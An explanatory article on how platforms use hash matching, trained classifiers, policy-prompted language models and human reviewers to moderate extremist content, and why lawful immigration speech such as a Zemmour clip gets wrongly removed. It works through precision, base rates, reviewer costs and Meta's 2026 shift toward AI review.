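# Human review of automated extremist-content moderation and the wrongful removal of lawful speech on immigration

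## How posts are flagged, reviewed and removed

Content moderation is deciding which posts an online platform keeps and which it removes. The largest platforms receive far more posts than people could read, so they use software to search for terrorist propaganda, hate speech and other material their rules forbid. Platforms remove some flagged posts automatically and send the rest to reviewers, people who apply the platform's rules to individual posts. Mistakes happen at both stages, and a recurring one is the removal of lawful political speech about immigration, meaning expression on public affairs that breaks no law where someone posts it, however harsh or unpopular. Software can easily confuse such speech with extremism because violent movements also talk about migration, sometimes in nearly the same words.

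### One post on its way through Facebook

In July 2023 an administrator of the official Facebook page of Éric Zemmour, a French politician who had run for president the year before, posted a 50-second interview clip. In it Zemmour says that Africa has had a population explosion while Europe's population has not grown, "so the power balance has shifted". The caption ends with the claim that now "there are four Africans for one European and Africa colonizes Europe". The ratio was closer to two to one in 2021, according to United Nations figures. Zemmour uses no slur and does not call for anyone's expulsion.

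The clip's history is public because a complaint about it reached the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews decisions by Meta, Facebook's owner. In its ruling, *Politician’s Comments on Demographic Changes*, a majority of the Board described the clip as protected, if controversial, opinion on immigration.

A platform may first compare an uploaded image or video with stored material. It computes a hash of the file, a number from which the original cannot be rebuilt, and looks for a match in a database. Cryptographic hashes find only exact copies. Perceptual hashes are similar for files that look alike, so they can also find altered copies. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit with 39 member platforms at the end of 2025, runs a shared hash database. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) gives its size as about 2.4 million hashes, covering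 some 408,000 distinct items. Adding a hash does not remove matching content from other members' platforms, because each member decides under its own rules what to do about a match.

Matching works well for known propaganda videos because a person has already judged the content. Once someone had watched and labelled the footage of the 2019 Christchurch mosque attack, software only had to establish whether a new file contained the same footage. An opinion expressed in new words has no stored copy to match. Even near-copies can be hard to classify correctly. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives the example of a misleading news image in three versions: the original, a screenshot of it with a menu bar along the top, and a copy in which two small word changes make the headline true. People can easily tell the third from the others, but this is difficult for software.

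A wrong database entry can also cause repeated wrongful removals. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) concerns a drawing of policemen beating a man, which a Meta reviewer had mistakenly added to one of the company's internal matching banks. Unlike GIFCT's shared database, these banks can delete posts automatically. Of the 215 users who appealed, 210 won, but the drawing stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case. Meta required two reviewers to agree before an image entered that kind of bank. It also had an alarm for entries that led to many successful appeals, but a month after it went off, nobody had removed the drawing.

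### Trained classifiers and models that take a written policy

For material without a match, platforms use a classifier, a model that predicts a post's score or label for a category such as hate speech or terrorist content. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes how platforms have usually built classifiers. Policy staff turn the rules into guidelines, annotators label examples by those guidelines, and engineers adjust the model's internal weights until its output fits the labels, so the model never receives the text of the rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) makes the same point about the company's older classifiers, which infer the policy from similarities among the examples that annotators marked unsafe. Changing the policy therefore requires retraining the classifier, usually on new labels.

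A language model can instead take the rule as part of its input, every time. In the notation of *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the prompt joins an instruction, a policy and the content, and the model estimates the probability of a violation given all three. Put side by side:

- trained classifier: score = f(post), with the rule implicit in f
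- prompted model: score = f(instruction, policy, post)

The platform changes the rule by editing a document, but the system can still output a number. Google's ShieldGemma, one of the systems that *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tests, calculates a probability from how strongly the model favours "Yes" over "No" as its answer, and counts anything above 0.5 as a violation.

The Zemmour clip's score would depend heavily on what the policy document contains. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) prints a sample policy under which hate speech includes content that "attacks, demeans, dehumanizes" people for a protected characteristic, such as immigrant or refugee status. The policy doesn't specify whether a claim like "Africa colonizes Europe" demeans Africans. Meta told the Oversight Board that claiming a group is "colonizing" a place is not an attack "so long as it does not amount to a call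 for exclusion". A model without that rule in its prompt would have to rely on its training to decide.

Writing everything down does not fully solve the problem either. Palla and colleagues cite research in which models performed differently when bullet points replaced paragraphs, or when capitals and spacing changed. *Case as Judge* (2026) likewise warns that small changes in a policy's wording can flip the decision on an unchanged post. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, used four hate-speech datasets to test six configurations of models that choose among fixed answers. Supplying the dataset's own definition of hate speech did not reliably improve the results. Past decisions may help more than definitions, at least for some models. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, added similar, already decided cases to the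 input of two such models. One generally got better at picking the right rule. The other often flagged a different number of posts without getting better at telling acceptable posts from unacceptable ones.

Cost used to be the other objection to policy-following models. OpenAI said in October 2025 that its own was too slow and expensive to run on everything, so it used small classifiers internally to pick out content that needed a closer look. It also said that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels could still be more accurate. But *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) reports a policy-following model that equals or beats much larger ones across seven harm areas at about 1% of their size, and Meta has been moving newer AI systems into its enforcement since early 2026. Many platforms will probably run both kinds of model for some time.

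### From the score to the appeal

At Meta, a separate enforcement system uses a post's score to determine whether to delete it, show it to fewer people, or send it to a review team. The threshold is the score above which a post is flagged, queued or removed.

Posts and user reports that need human review join a queue, which Meta orders by severity, by how fast a post is spreading and by how likely it is to break the rules. Using scores to choose which posts people review first, while leaving the decision to them, is called triage. Reports that rank too low can be closed without review, as happened with Zemmour's clip. Two users reported it on July 9, but neither report ranked high enough within 48 hours, and Meta's system closed both. A person reviewed the clip only after one of those users appealed on July 11. That reviewer left it up, and the Board later agreed, so the first outcome was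 right even though nobody had looked at the post.

Reviewers work through their assigned queues one post at a time. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, they may get extra context, for instance on a slur that some people use about themselves, and can escalate hard cases to specialists. Their decisions become training data, so the classifier can reproduce a reviewer's habitual mistake.

If a classifier had scored the clip high enough for removal, the page would have received a notice and probably a strike. According to Meta's *Taking down violating content*, the notice refers to the rule and usually offers "another look". As of November 2024, Meta's *Restricting accounts* lists a warning for the first strike, limits on particular features for two to six strikes, a one-day block on new posts for the seventh, and a 30-day block from the tenth. Users who violate the policy on dangerous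 organizations can lose access to live video or advertising from the first strike. A harsh post on immigration can therefore bring heavier penalties if the software classifies it as support for extremists than if it classifies it as hate speech.

A successful appeal restores the post and cancels the strike on the user's account. An appeal may be decided without human review. In one case from the war in Gaza, the Oversight Board found that Meta had relied only on a classifier score both to remove a video of the aftermath of a strike near Al-Shifa Hospital and to reject the user's appeal. A second human review does not guarantee a correction either. CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, records a post that two reviewers judged to be praise of a terrorist organization. The post then went into a special queue for likely mistakes, which had fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers, and none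 of them reviewed it.

### Four categories that often run together

"Extremist content" can mean several things, and a removal may be right for one and wrong for another.

Terrorist content is the narrowest category. GIFCT adds material to its database based on who produced it and what it does, with labels for glorifying terrorist acts, graphic violence, recruitment and instruction, and imminent threats. An attacker's livestream is easy to classify. But about three-quarters of the hashes with these labels carry the glorification label, and identifying glorification takes more interpretation than recognizing a filmed murder.

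Countries define illegal hate speech differently. In France, a court fined Zemmour 10,000 euros for calling child migrants "thieves", "killers" and "rapists". Another French court convicted him for remarks he made on television in 2016, including that France had been living through "an invasion, a colonization" for thirty years and that Muslims should have to choose between Islam and France. The European Court of Human Rights let that conviction stand.

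A platform's rules can also forbid speech that the law allows. In the Oversight Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025), a majority held that Meta should remove two posts, one from Poland and one from Germany, under its Hateful Conduct policy. Both had appeared before the 2024 European elections. Violating that policy does not make a post a crime in either country.

The clip belongs to the remaining category, lawful speech that shares themes with extremists. An extremist narrative is a storyline that extremist movements use. The one at issue here is the Great Replacement, the claim that somebody is deliberately replacing white Europeans through migration. The theory helped inspire the Christchurch attacker, who killed 51 people, and is central to Zemmour's politics. The Board's experts said nobody disputes that migration has increased, and that the theory is a conspiracy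 theory because it claims someone planned the increase. The clip doesn't mention a plot, but the speaker, the subject and even the word "colonize" are the same as in the 2016 remarks that led to a conviction. A classifier that relied on any of these features would have trouble telling the clip from those remarks, and a tired reviewer might too.

### Counting the errors

A false positive, such as the Colombian cartoon, is a post flagged or removed for breaking a rule it does not break. A false negative is a violating post that the system or the reviewer misses, such as the two posts with hateful emojis that Meta left up until the Oversight Board overruled it. Whether a removal is correct depends on the rule applied, so a platform with a strict policy can correctly remove a lawful post.

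An invented example shows how the measures fit together. Take 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 break the hate-speech rule. The base rate, the share of all posts that violate the rule before any filtering, is 1%. The same classifier, at two thresholds, might give these results:

| | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts flagged | 900 | 600 |
| Violating posts missed (false negatives) | 100 | 400 |
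| Non-violating posts flagged (false positives) | 1,980 | 198 |
| Non-violating posts left alone | 97,020 | 98,802 |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 0.2% |
| Precision | 31% | 75% |

Recall is the share of all violating posts that get flagged, here 900 out of 1,000 at the lower threshold and 600 out of 1,000 at the higher one. The false-positive rate is the share of all non-violating posts that get flagged. Precision is the share of flagged posts that violate the rule, which is 900 out of 2,880 at the lower threshold. Most flags can be wrong even when the false-positive rate is only 2%, because non-violating posts greatly outnumber violating ones.

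Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 spares 1,782 innocent posts but lets through 300 more bad ones. A better classifier would reduce both kinds of error, but with any given classifier a platform can only reduce one by accepting more of the other. Meta has moved in both directions. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, it temporarily lowered its thresholds for content from Israel and Gaza, which made misses less likely and wrongful removals more likely. In January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that Meta would require much more confidence before its filters removed anything, and acknowledged that "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

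Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the company's estimate that one to two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, at a time when it was removing millions of items a day. That implies a precision of roughly 80% to 90% across all its rules, excluding spam attacks. There is no separate figure for posts about immigration. Meta then reported cutting mistakes in the United States by half. This does not by itself show that removals became more accurate, since a platform that removes half as much at the same error rate also halves its mistakes.

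Platforms can also set two thresholds. In the example, a platform could automatically remove the 798 posts scoring above 0.9, with a person involved only if the user appeals. It could send the 2,082 posts scoring between 0.7 and 0.9 to human-in-the-loop review, in which a person decides before the platform acts. Only 300 of those 2,082 posts, about one in seven, break the rule.

Much of the argument over moderation is about who should decide such posts. Some want a person to judge every one, and the 798 as well, with software only finding and ranking them. Others think the better models now classify these posts more accurately and consistently than a hurried reviewer, and should make most of the decisions. The other dispute is about what the rule should be, and would remain even if every rule were applied correctly. A minority of the Oversight Board accepted that people must be free to criticize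 immigration, but thought Meta's policies were too weak against the combined effect of many posts spreading the replacement theory. Meta had considered a rule against hateful conspiracy theories but dropped it, judging that it would remove too much political speech.

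## The case for classifiers that assist and people who decide

Most people who want software kept in a supporting role would still use it, because a reviewer who drew posts at random would spend nearly the whole day on harmless ones. They object to deleting a post that no person has looked at. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, York and McSherry (2026) recommend that automated systems "help, not replace, human moderators". Software would sort posts for review, and people would decide which to remove.

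This position allows some automatic removal, for instance when a file matches a video that a person has already judged. The EFF also endorses the Santa Clara Principles, which say that platforms should use automation to find or remove posts only when they have "sufficiently high confidence" in its accuracy. That confidence is hard to reach when violations are rare, and this is the main argument for having people decide on newly written posts about immigration.

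### A million posts

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, estimated that 0.29% of tweets on one day in 2022 were hateful. At that base rate, 2,900 of a million posts would break the rule and 997,100 wouldn't. A classifier with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate would flag 2,610 of the posts that break the rule and 19,942 of those that don't, so its precision would be about 12%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision was 31% in the earlier example, where 1% of posts broke the rule, so the drop comes entirely from the lower base rate.

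In general, with base rate b, recall r and false-positive rate f:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Before any filtering, there is one violating post for every 344 innocent ones. The classifier is 45 times as likely to flag a violating post as an innocent one (90% against 2%), so flagged posts include one violating post for every 7.6 innocent ones. To reach 90% precision at the same recall, it could flag only 290 innocent posts in the million, a false-positive rate of about 0.03%, which is almost seventy times lower than the current 2%.

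Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, hides the problem. The classifier above correctly classifies about 98% of the million posts, while a program that never flagged anything would correctly classify about 99.7%. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026), which tests language models on online hate speech, therefore uses precision and recall as its main measures and reports accuracy only as a supplement.

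At these odds, deleting every flagged post unread removes 7.6 innocent posts for each violating one, so it makes sense only if leaving up one violating post is more than 7.6 times as bad as deleting one innocent post. Some people may hold that view about incitement to violence. It is much harder to defend for ordinary hostile remarks about migrants, when many of the innocent posts are political opinions.

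Reading the flagged posts takes time, but not an impossible amount. At 30 seconds each, the 22,552 flags need about 188 hours, or between 23 and 24 eight-hour shifts. Suppose that each reviewer gets one flagged post in ten wrong, whether it breaks the rule or not:

| | Violating posts removed | Innocent posts removed | Share of removals that are right | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every flagged post | 2,610 | 19,942 | 12% | 0 |
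| One reviewer decides | 2,349 | 1,994 | 54% | 188 |
| Majority of three reviewers | 2,537 | 558 | 82% | 564 |

A single fallible reviewer spares nine-tenths of the innocent posts, yet almost half of the remaining removals are wrong. Rare violations are therefore a problem for human reviewers as well as for software. The last row assumes that reviewers err independently. They probably don't, because an ambiguous post can mislead all three, so a third opinion would help less than the table indicates. Reviewers also disagree often enough to matter. In the *Rulemapping* test, two lay annotators disagreed on 132 of 1,000 posts.

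Automation also increases the number of wrongful removals because, as Meta's *False Positive Volume* notes, they rise with the volume of enforcement even if precision stays the same. A system that met the 90% target would delete 290 innocent posts in every million, or 29,000 a day on a platform with a hundred million daily posts. Automation can also repeat one reviewer's mistake on every copy of a post, as happened with the Colombian police cartoon.

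The table is unfair to automatic removal in one respect, because a sensible platform would set a higher threshold for deletion and accept more misses. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how well real classifiers separate the two kinds of post, which differs greatly between terrorist videos and hate speech.

### A detector with a narrow target

In at least one published test, a detector did better than the 0.03% target. The company Faculty built it with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, to find Islamic State propaganda. Faculty's *Flagging extremist content online* (2018) reports a test on about 100,000 audio and video files not used in training. The detector found 94% of the propaganda and wrongly flagged 0.005% of everything else. On a site with five million uploads a day, that would mean about 250 false flags a day. Faculty thought a single analyst could screen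 them, which would allow roughly two minutes per video.

Those figures are the developer's own, and the false-positive rate is based on very few mistakes. Even if nearly all of the 100,000 test files were harmless, a rate of 0.005% means only five false alarms. Five is consistent with a true rate that would produce anywhere from about 80 to nearly 600 false flags a day on such a site. The developer also chose the threshold using results from these same files, which tends to make a system look more accurate than it is. Still, even 600 in five million is a rate of 0.012%, well below what the hate-speech classifier would need.

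The narrow target probably explains much of this. One organization made the videos, so they are likely to share features that ordinary uploads lack. Faculty kept the inner workings secret, but described a model that learned several underlying signals and combined them. Whether a video is Islamic State propaganda is also close to a question of fact, on which two informed people will usually agree. Hateful posts about migrants, by contrast, come from thousands of unconnected authors, who use much the same words as people arguing about asylum law. Whether a post counts as hateful often depends on whom the writer is attacking and why.

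Even this detector would need someone to check its flags. If 50 of the five million uploads were Islamic State propaganda, it would find 47 of them and wrongly flag 250 other videos, so only 16% of its flags would be correct. Faculty included the analyst in its plan for this reason, and chose a very low false-positive rate because false alarms would otherwise "quickly overwhelm and discredit the system".

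Identifying who produced a video also doesn't establish why someone is sharing it. In an interview for the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, Brian Fishman, then Facebook's counterterrorism policy manager, said the company wanted to let users share terrorist images to criticize or mock them, while stopping others from recruiting with the same images. "Context is everything," he said, and Facebook needed people to judge it. The same problem arises when someone quotes a racist slogan about migrants to condemn it, except that the classifier doesn't have a logo to detect.

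### One day on Twitter

For hate speech, the best evidence on real posts comes from Tonneau and colleagues. They started with all 375 million public tweets posted in a 24-hour period in September 2022, each collected about ten minutes after it appeared. They then drew 45,000 original tweets for each of eight languages and each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter, or 540,000 in total. In each group, 30,000 tweets were a random sample and 15,000 came from a sample that favoured tweets with likes, replies and shares.

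Three native or near-native speakers labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. "Hateful" followed Twitter's policy at the time, which covered inciting violence against people or directly attacking them because of a characteristic such as race, nationality or religion. Abuse that did not target people for such a characteristic counted as offensive. Hateful tweets most often targeted race, ethnicity and national origin. Agreement between annotators was moderate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The first author checked every tweet that anyone had marked as hateful.

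Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter had suspended the accounts that posted another 8.6%. The rest had been deleted, but the researchers couldn't tell from the data whether Twitter or the user had deleted them. With other characteristics held constant, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to have disappeared than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. Hateful tweets were about as likely to have disappeared as neutral ones. Violent hateful tweets were no more likely to have disappeared than other hateful tweets, but the main comparison included only 60 violent tweets, so the researchers could have missed a difference of up to about 15 points.

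Elon Musk bought Twitter during those five months, but Tonneau and colleagues attribute most of the result to the earlier management. Its team stayed for roughly the first month and left even blatant calls for violence online. The finding counts against the view that excessive removal is the main danger. Twitter was already using both software and people, and we can't tell from the audit which of them let a given tweet through. The case for human decisions therefore requires evidence that people both spare innocent posts and find more of the hateful ones.

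To see whether software could have found them by itself, the researchers tested widely downloaded open classifiers and Perspective API, a commercial service that scores text for toxicity, and kept whichever did best in each language. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. They summarized performance with average precision, which is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. The best score was 0.31, for French. English scored 0.11, German 0.12 and Turkish 0.02.

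Classifiers score much higher than this on standard test sets. People who build those sets often search for hateful keywords, because a random sample would contain almost no hate. In *NAIJAHATE*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters on Nigerian Twitter. A model trained specially on Nigerian tweets had an average precision of 83% to 90% on test sets rich in hate, but 34% on a random sample of about 30,000 tweets, of which 0.16% were hateful. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell from 60% to 3%. A buyer who saw only the figures from hate-rich test sets would badly underestimate how many innocent posts a system would flag.

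Raising the threshold didn't make the classifiers in the 2026 study reliable either. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest scores, 38% on average were offensive without attacking a protected group, as a tweet swearing at a minister over asylum policy would be. Others quoted hate without endorsing it, or depended on context or unusual spelling. A person might clear such posts after reading the whole sentence, but some scored as high as the worst hate on the platform.

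The same classifiers were much better at ranking posts. About half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. In a million posts with the average base rate, a reviewer would read 32,000 to find about 1,450 hateful ones, or one in 22, compared with one in 345 when picking at random. It would be reasonable to have people review those 32,000 posts, but indefensible to delete them all. The invented classifier in the opening calculation was considerably better than these real ones, finding 90% of the hateful posts in only 22,552 flags.

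### What the GPT-5.1 result can bear

Most of the open classifiers were older systems, so Tonneau and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1, a leading language model when they chose it. It caught many of the hateful tweets, but only with very low precision. Supporters of human review can fairly point out that a far more capable model showed the same trade-off.

The test was demanding, though, and perhaps unfair to the model. The annotators followed Twitter's rule against direct attacks and incitement, while GPT-5.1 received a different definition, under which hate speech often includes "subtle or implicit negativity toward a group based on identity". A grudging remark about immigrants could fit that definition without being a direct attack, so the model may have been marked wrong for following its instructions. It was also told, however, to pass posts that were merely political or offensive. The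 model could answer only 0 or 1, so the researchers had no score they could use to set a stricter threshold. A prompt containing the platform's actual rule might have produced noticeably fewer false positives.

The doubt is greater because the random English sample contained just 58 hateful tweets out of 30,000. If all three annotators had missed another 30, or one in every thousand tweets, a model's correct detections of those 30 would have been counted as false positives. The first author checked only tweets that at least one annotator had marked, so that check could not catch such cases.

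Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5.1, but no one seems to have published a test of any of them on a representative sample of posts. The researchers also did not test Twitter's internal classifiers, which could draw on an account's history and other signals. The result therefore does not show how well the best current system would perform. It does mean that anyone proposing to let such a system delete posts should first show its precision on ordinary posts, at the ordinary base rate and under the rule they intend to enforce, because a high score on a collection that is one-third hate does not establish that precision.

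The study also covers only text, and only from a single day. News events can change what people post about migration. After an attack by an asylum seeker, for instance, hate and angry but permissible argument would probably both increase, and precision could rise or fall.

### What it would cost to look

If software can rank posts but can't be trusted to judge them, can a platform afford the people to do it? Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which reviewers worked down a ranked list of tweets. To rank each tweet, they multiplied a classifier's score by the logarithm of one plus the number of likes, replies and shares the tweet received in its first ten minutes. This early engagement was a proxy for how many people would see the tweet, so a hateful tweet that was spreading ranked above one that nobody had noticed.

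The number of tweets they could check in a day was:

tweets checked = moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day / reviewers per tweet

The basic version assumed that each moderator reviewed 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day and that three moderators independently reviewed every tweet, so each position covered about 267 tweets a day. The hourly rate is close to the 75 to 100 items that the researchers took from an account of real moderation work. Large platforms generally use fewer than three reviewers, but the researchers chose three because annotators often disagreed.

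Prompt review by the existing staff of X (formerly Twitter) would have prevented only about a quarter of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over the six languages with staffing figures. The researchers based this estimate on the moderator numbers X reported for August to October 2023 and assumed that 31% of the work concerned hate speech. Engagement would have fallen noticeably in English, French and German, but hardly at all in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

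More ambitious targets need far more people. The table gives the simulated requirements for all eight languages together, at 100 tweets an hour, with costs as a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion:

| Target | Reviewers per tweet | Moderator positions | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 3 | 21,665 | 7.9% |
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 1 | 7,222 | 2.6% |
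| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 26,654 | 16.6% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 1 | 8,885 | 5.5% |

Preventing engagement takes less work because most hateful tweets have hardly any audience. Two-thirds had no engagement in the first ten minutes, while the top 11% accounted for 80% of it. A platform can therefore ignore many hateful tweets and still protect most readers. This has mixed effects for lawful speakers. An obscure post will probably never reach a reviewer, but a popular one about immigration will get there quickly because the ranking puts posts with more reach first.

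Tonneau and colleagues call this affordable. For English alone, preventing 80% of engagement would cost about 1.3% of revenue, roughly $66 million a year, compared with a maximum fine of 10% of global turnover under Britain's Online Safety Act. For German, the cost would be about $21 million, less than half the maximum fine of 50 million euros under the Network Enforcement Act, the German law then in force. The comparison is weaker for all eight languages together, because the difference between the cost, 7.9% of revenue, and the 10% maximum fine was not statistically significant. A maximum fine is also a weak guide to what a company will spend, because the company may never have to pay it. The researchers concede this, noting that hateful German tweets disappeared no more often than those in languages without a comparable law.

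A larger gap in the argument is that the simulation counts every hateful tweet that reaches reviewers as removed in time and doesn't count innocent tweets that they remove by mistake. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that moderation without human review both leaves more hate online and removes more legitimate speech. Their classifier results support the automated side of that comparison, but they would also need evidence of how reviewers perform under real conditions. The table with the invented reviewers shows how much reviewers' accuracy matters. If one reviewer wrongly condemned 1% of innocent flagged posts instead of 10%, and still caught nine-tenths of the violating ones, about 92% of removals would be right instead of 54%.

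### Reviewers who know the language

A statistic about Facebook's Arabic moderation bears directly on this gap, though people often cite it for a different purpose. According to the EFF, internal documents showed that Facebook's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed the documents, and news organizations published stories based on them in October 2021. *The Facebook Papers* (2021), from ISD, a research group that helped the news site Politico review some of the documents, dates them to late 2020.

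The Associated Press attributes the 77% to people. Israel Hayom's *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), a long version of the agency's story, describes contract reviewers, mostly Moroccans, who were confused by some thirty Arabic dialects and flagged inoffensive posts as terrorist content. A shorter version from MPR News (2021), under the same headline, also attributes the mistakes to "the moderators". The agency was one of the organizations that had the redacted documents, and it worked from them, so its account is more reliable than the EFF's, although neither quotes the sentence containing the figure.

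It is also unclear what the 77% is a share of. Read literally, it would be a false-positive rate, meaning that reviewers wrongly flagged 77 of every 100 inoffensive Arabic posts they saw as terrorist content. It could also mean that 77 of every 100 posts flagged as terrorist content were inoffensive, a precision of 23%. The second reading seems more likely, but the published accounts don't say how many posts the company checked or how it chose them. Under either reading, the number is not the share of all Arabic posts that Facebook deleted.

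The documents point to problems with the software. According to one, Facebook relied too heavily on automated filters in much of the Arab world, leading to "a lot of false positives and a media backlash". Facebook also found that nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed were wrong. That figure probably overstates the general error rate, since people are more likely to appeal when they think they are right. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) studied Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, many of them about Palestine. Most of its Arab annotators thought the posts broke no Facebook rule, though they mostly agreed that hate speech should be removed. The result doesn't separate deletions by software from deletions by people.

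The Israel Hayom version makes it fairly clear what went wrong among the reviewers. The office in Casablanca had claimed it could handle every dialect, but its reviewers wrongly flagged 90% of one set of posts in Egyptian Arabic. Staff in Ireland complained that they had to use Google Translate because Facebook didn't assign them posts by the languages they knew. A reviewer in that position has little more context than the classifier, and may have less.

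The strongest case for human decisions requires reviewers who understand the language and the local politics and have enough time to use that knowledge, not just someone to click a button. Facebook's documents recommended hiring Arabic speakers from less-represented countries and restricting reviewers to dialects they knew, and the company told the Associated Press that it had since invested in such staff. The expense would vary by language. In the Twitter simulation, roughly 1,000 moderators prevented most engagement with hateful German tweets, while a comparable result in Arabic required at least ten times as many.

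## The case for letting AI models decide most cases

Supporters of automation can also point to the reviewers in Ireland who had to put Arabic posts through Google Translate. They want to compare a model with the reviewers a platform actually has, who may get half a minute per post and not know the dialect. If the model makes fewer mistakes than those reviewers, requiring a human decision means more wrongful removals, and knowing that a person made the decision is little comfort to people whose posts are deleted.

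Speed is another reason to let models decide. Facebook closed the two reports about Zemmour's clip without reading them, but a model could have read both in seconds. It could also handle an appeal that quickly, which matters to someone posting about that evening's vote on asylum law.

Human reviewers also disagree about borderline posts, so whether one is removed can depend on who reviews it. A single model applying a single policy should treat similar posts more consistently, but it will also repeat its mistakes. If it misclassifies one post that quotes a racist slogan to condemn it, it will probably misclassify most posts that do the same, whereas a hundred reviewers would reach different decisions.

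Human review costs more as it covers more languages. In the Twitter simulation, covering eight languages took thousands of moderators. A company can add computing power for a ninth language much faster than it can recruit and train people who speak it, although the model may not understand that language well.

Finally, automation can spare reviewers from harmful material. Many spend whole shifts watching killings and the abuse of children, often for low pay at outside contractors. This is a strong reason to let software handle beheading videos, but a much weaker one to let it handle opinions about immigration, which may be tiring or insulting to read yet are rarely traumatic. A platform could automate review of the videos and leave the opinions to people.

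### Meta's rollout in 2026

Meta has gone furthest in publicly putting this argument into practice. In March, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems, once each had consistently outperformed its existing methods, and rely less on outside contractors. According to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), the new tools use large language models. People would still make the most complex and consequential decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

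The company said the systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages. In early results it published, the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. User reports about the most impersonated celebrities also fell by over 80%.

None of those results concerns hate speech or extremism. A model can often identify a fake sporting goods shop by checking the logo, the prices and the address. A post that says "Africa colonizes Europe" has no similar details to check, so success against scams is only weak evidence that the same systems can judge such posts.

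The Oversight Board's leaders cautiously welcomed the plan in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues thought it could reduce false positives, improve moderation in neglected languages and spare reviewers from the worst material. They also warned that models still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and urged Meta to publish its test results. They described the coverage as 98% of languages. That would be a far bigger promise than Meta's, since a fairly small number of languages covers most people online.

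By June, language models had taken over about half of Meta's review requests, the Financial Times reported, with a goal of 90% or more for some kinds of violation by the end of 2026. The Decoder's summary of the report, *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, dates the halfway point to 2025, while Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, writes that Meta reached it by June 2026. The newspaper expected the shift to save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta disputed that cost was the reason and cited quality.

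Some reports overstate Meta's 90% goal. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes it as a share of staff, and *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, from the digital-rights network APC, describes it as a share of all moderation. The goal covers only some categories, and the published summaries don't specify whether hate speech is one of them. It also doesn't refer to removals that older classifiers already made without a reviewer. The models are replacing people at the next stage, where reviewers used to read the posts.

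### Thirteen percent fewer mistakes than whom?

Meta's main evidence comes from its own tests, in which it says the new models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and find 10% more real violations.

Taken at face value, these gains are useful. In the previous section's hypothetical million posts, a single reviewer removed 2,349 violating posts and 1,994 that broke no rules. With Meta's percentages, a model would remove 2,584 and 1,735. About 60% of removals would then be correct instead of 54%, and the model would save 188 hours of human reading. A supporter of automation could reasonably argue that a platform would need a good reason to reject these improvements.

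Meta claims that the models make 13% fewer mistakes than reviewers, but it hasn't given the underlying error rate, so four in ten removals could still be wrong. The models would get 1.74% of decisions wrong if reviewers get 2% wrong, and 17.4% if reviewers get 20% wrong. It is also unclear what counts as a mistake. Meta refers to mistakes made "when enforcing against violating content", which sounds like wrongful removals but could include choosing the wrong rule or the wrong penalty.

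The average could hide a bad result on immigration. Suppose reviewers are wrong 15% of the time on every topic, and nine-tenths of the test consists of scams, nudity and other material, where the model is wrong 12% of the time. The remaining tenth is hate speech, where the model is wrong 22.5% of the time, 1.5 times the reviewers' rate. The model's overall error rate is 13.05%, which is 13% lower than the reviewers' rate. Nothing suggests that Meta's results look like this, but without results by topic and language, nobody outside the company can rule it out. The company also hasn't said how many posts it tested or how it chose them.

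Meta trains its models on reviewers' past decisions, according to The Decoder, but a model can outperform the people it learned from. If one reviewer in ten gets a post wrong through haste, a model that learns from all ten can follow the majority and outperform most of them individually. But it will still learn a mistake that most of them make, such as deleting posts that quote a slur to condemn it. If similar reviewers also supplied the answers used to test the model, those deletions would count as correct.

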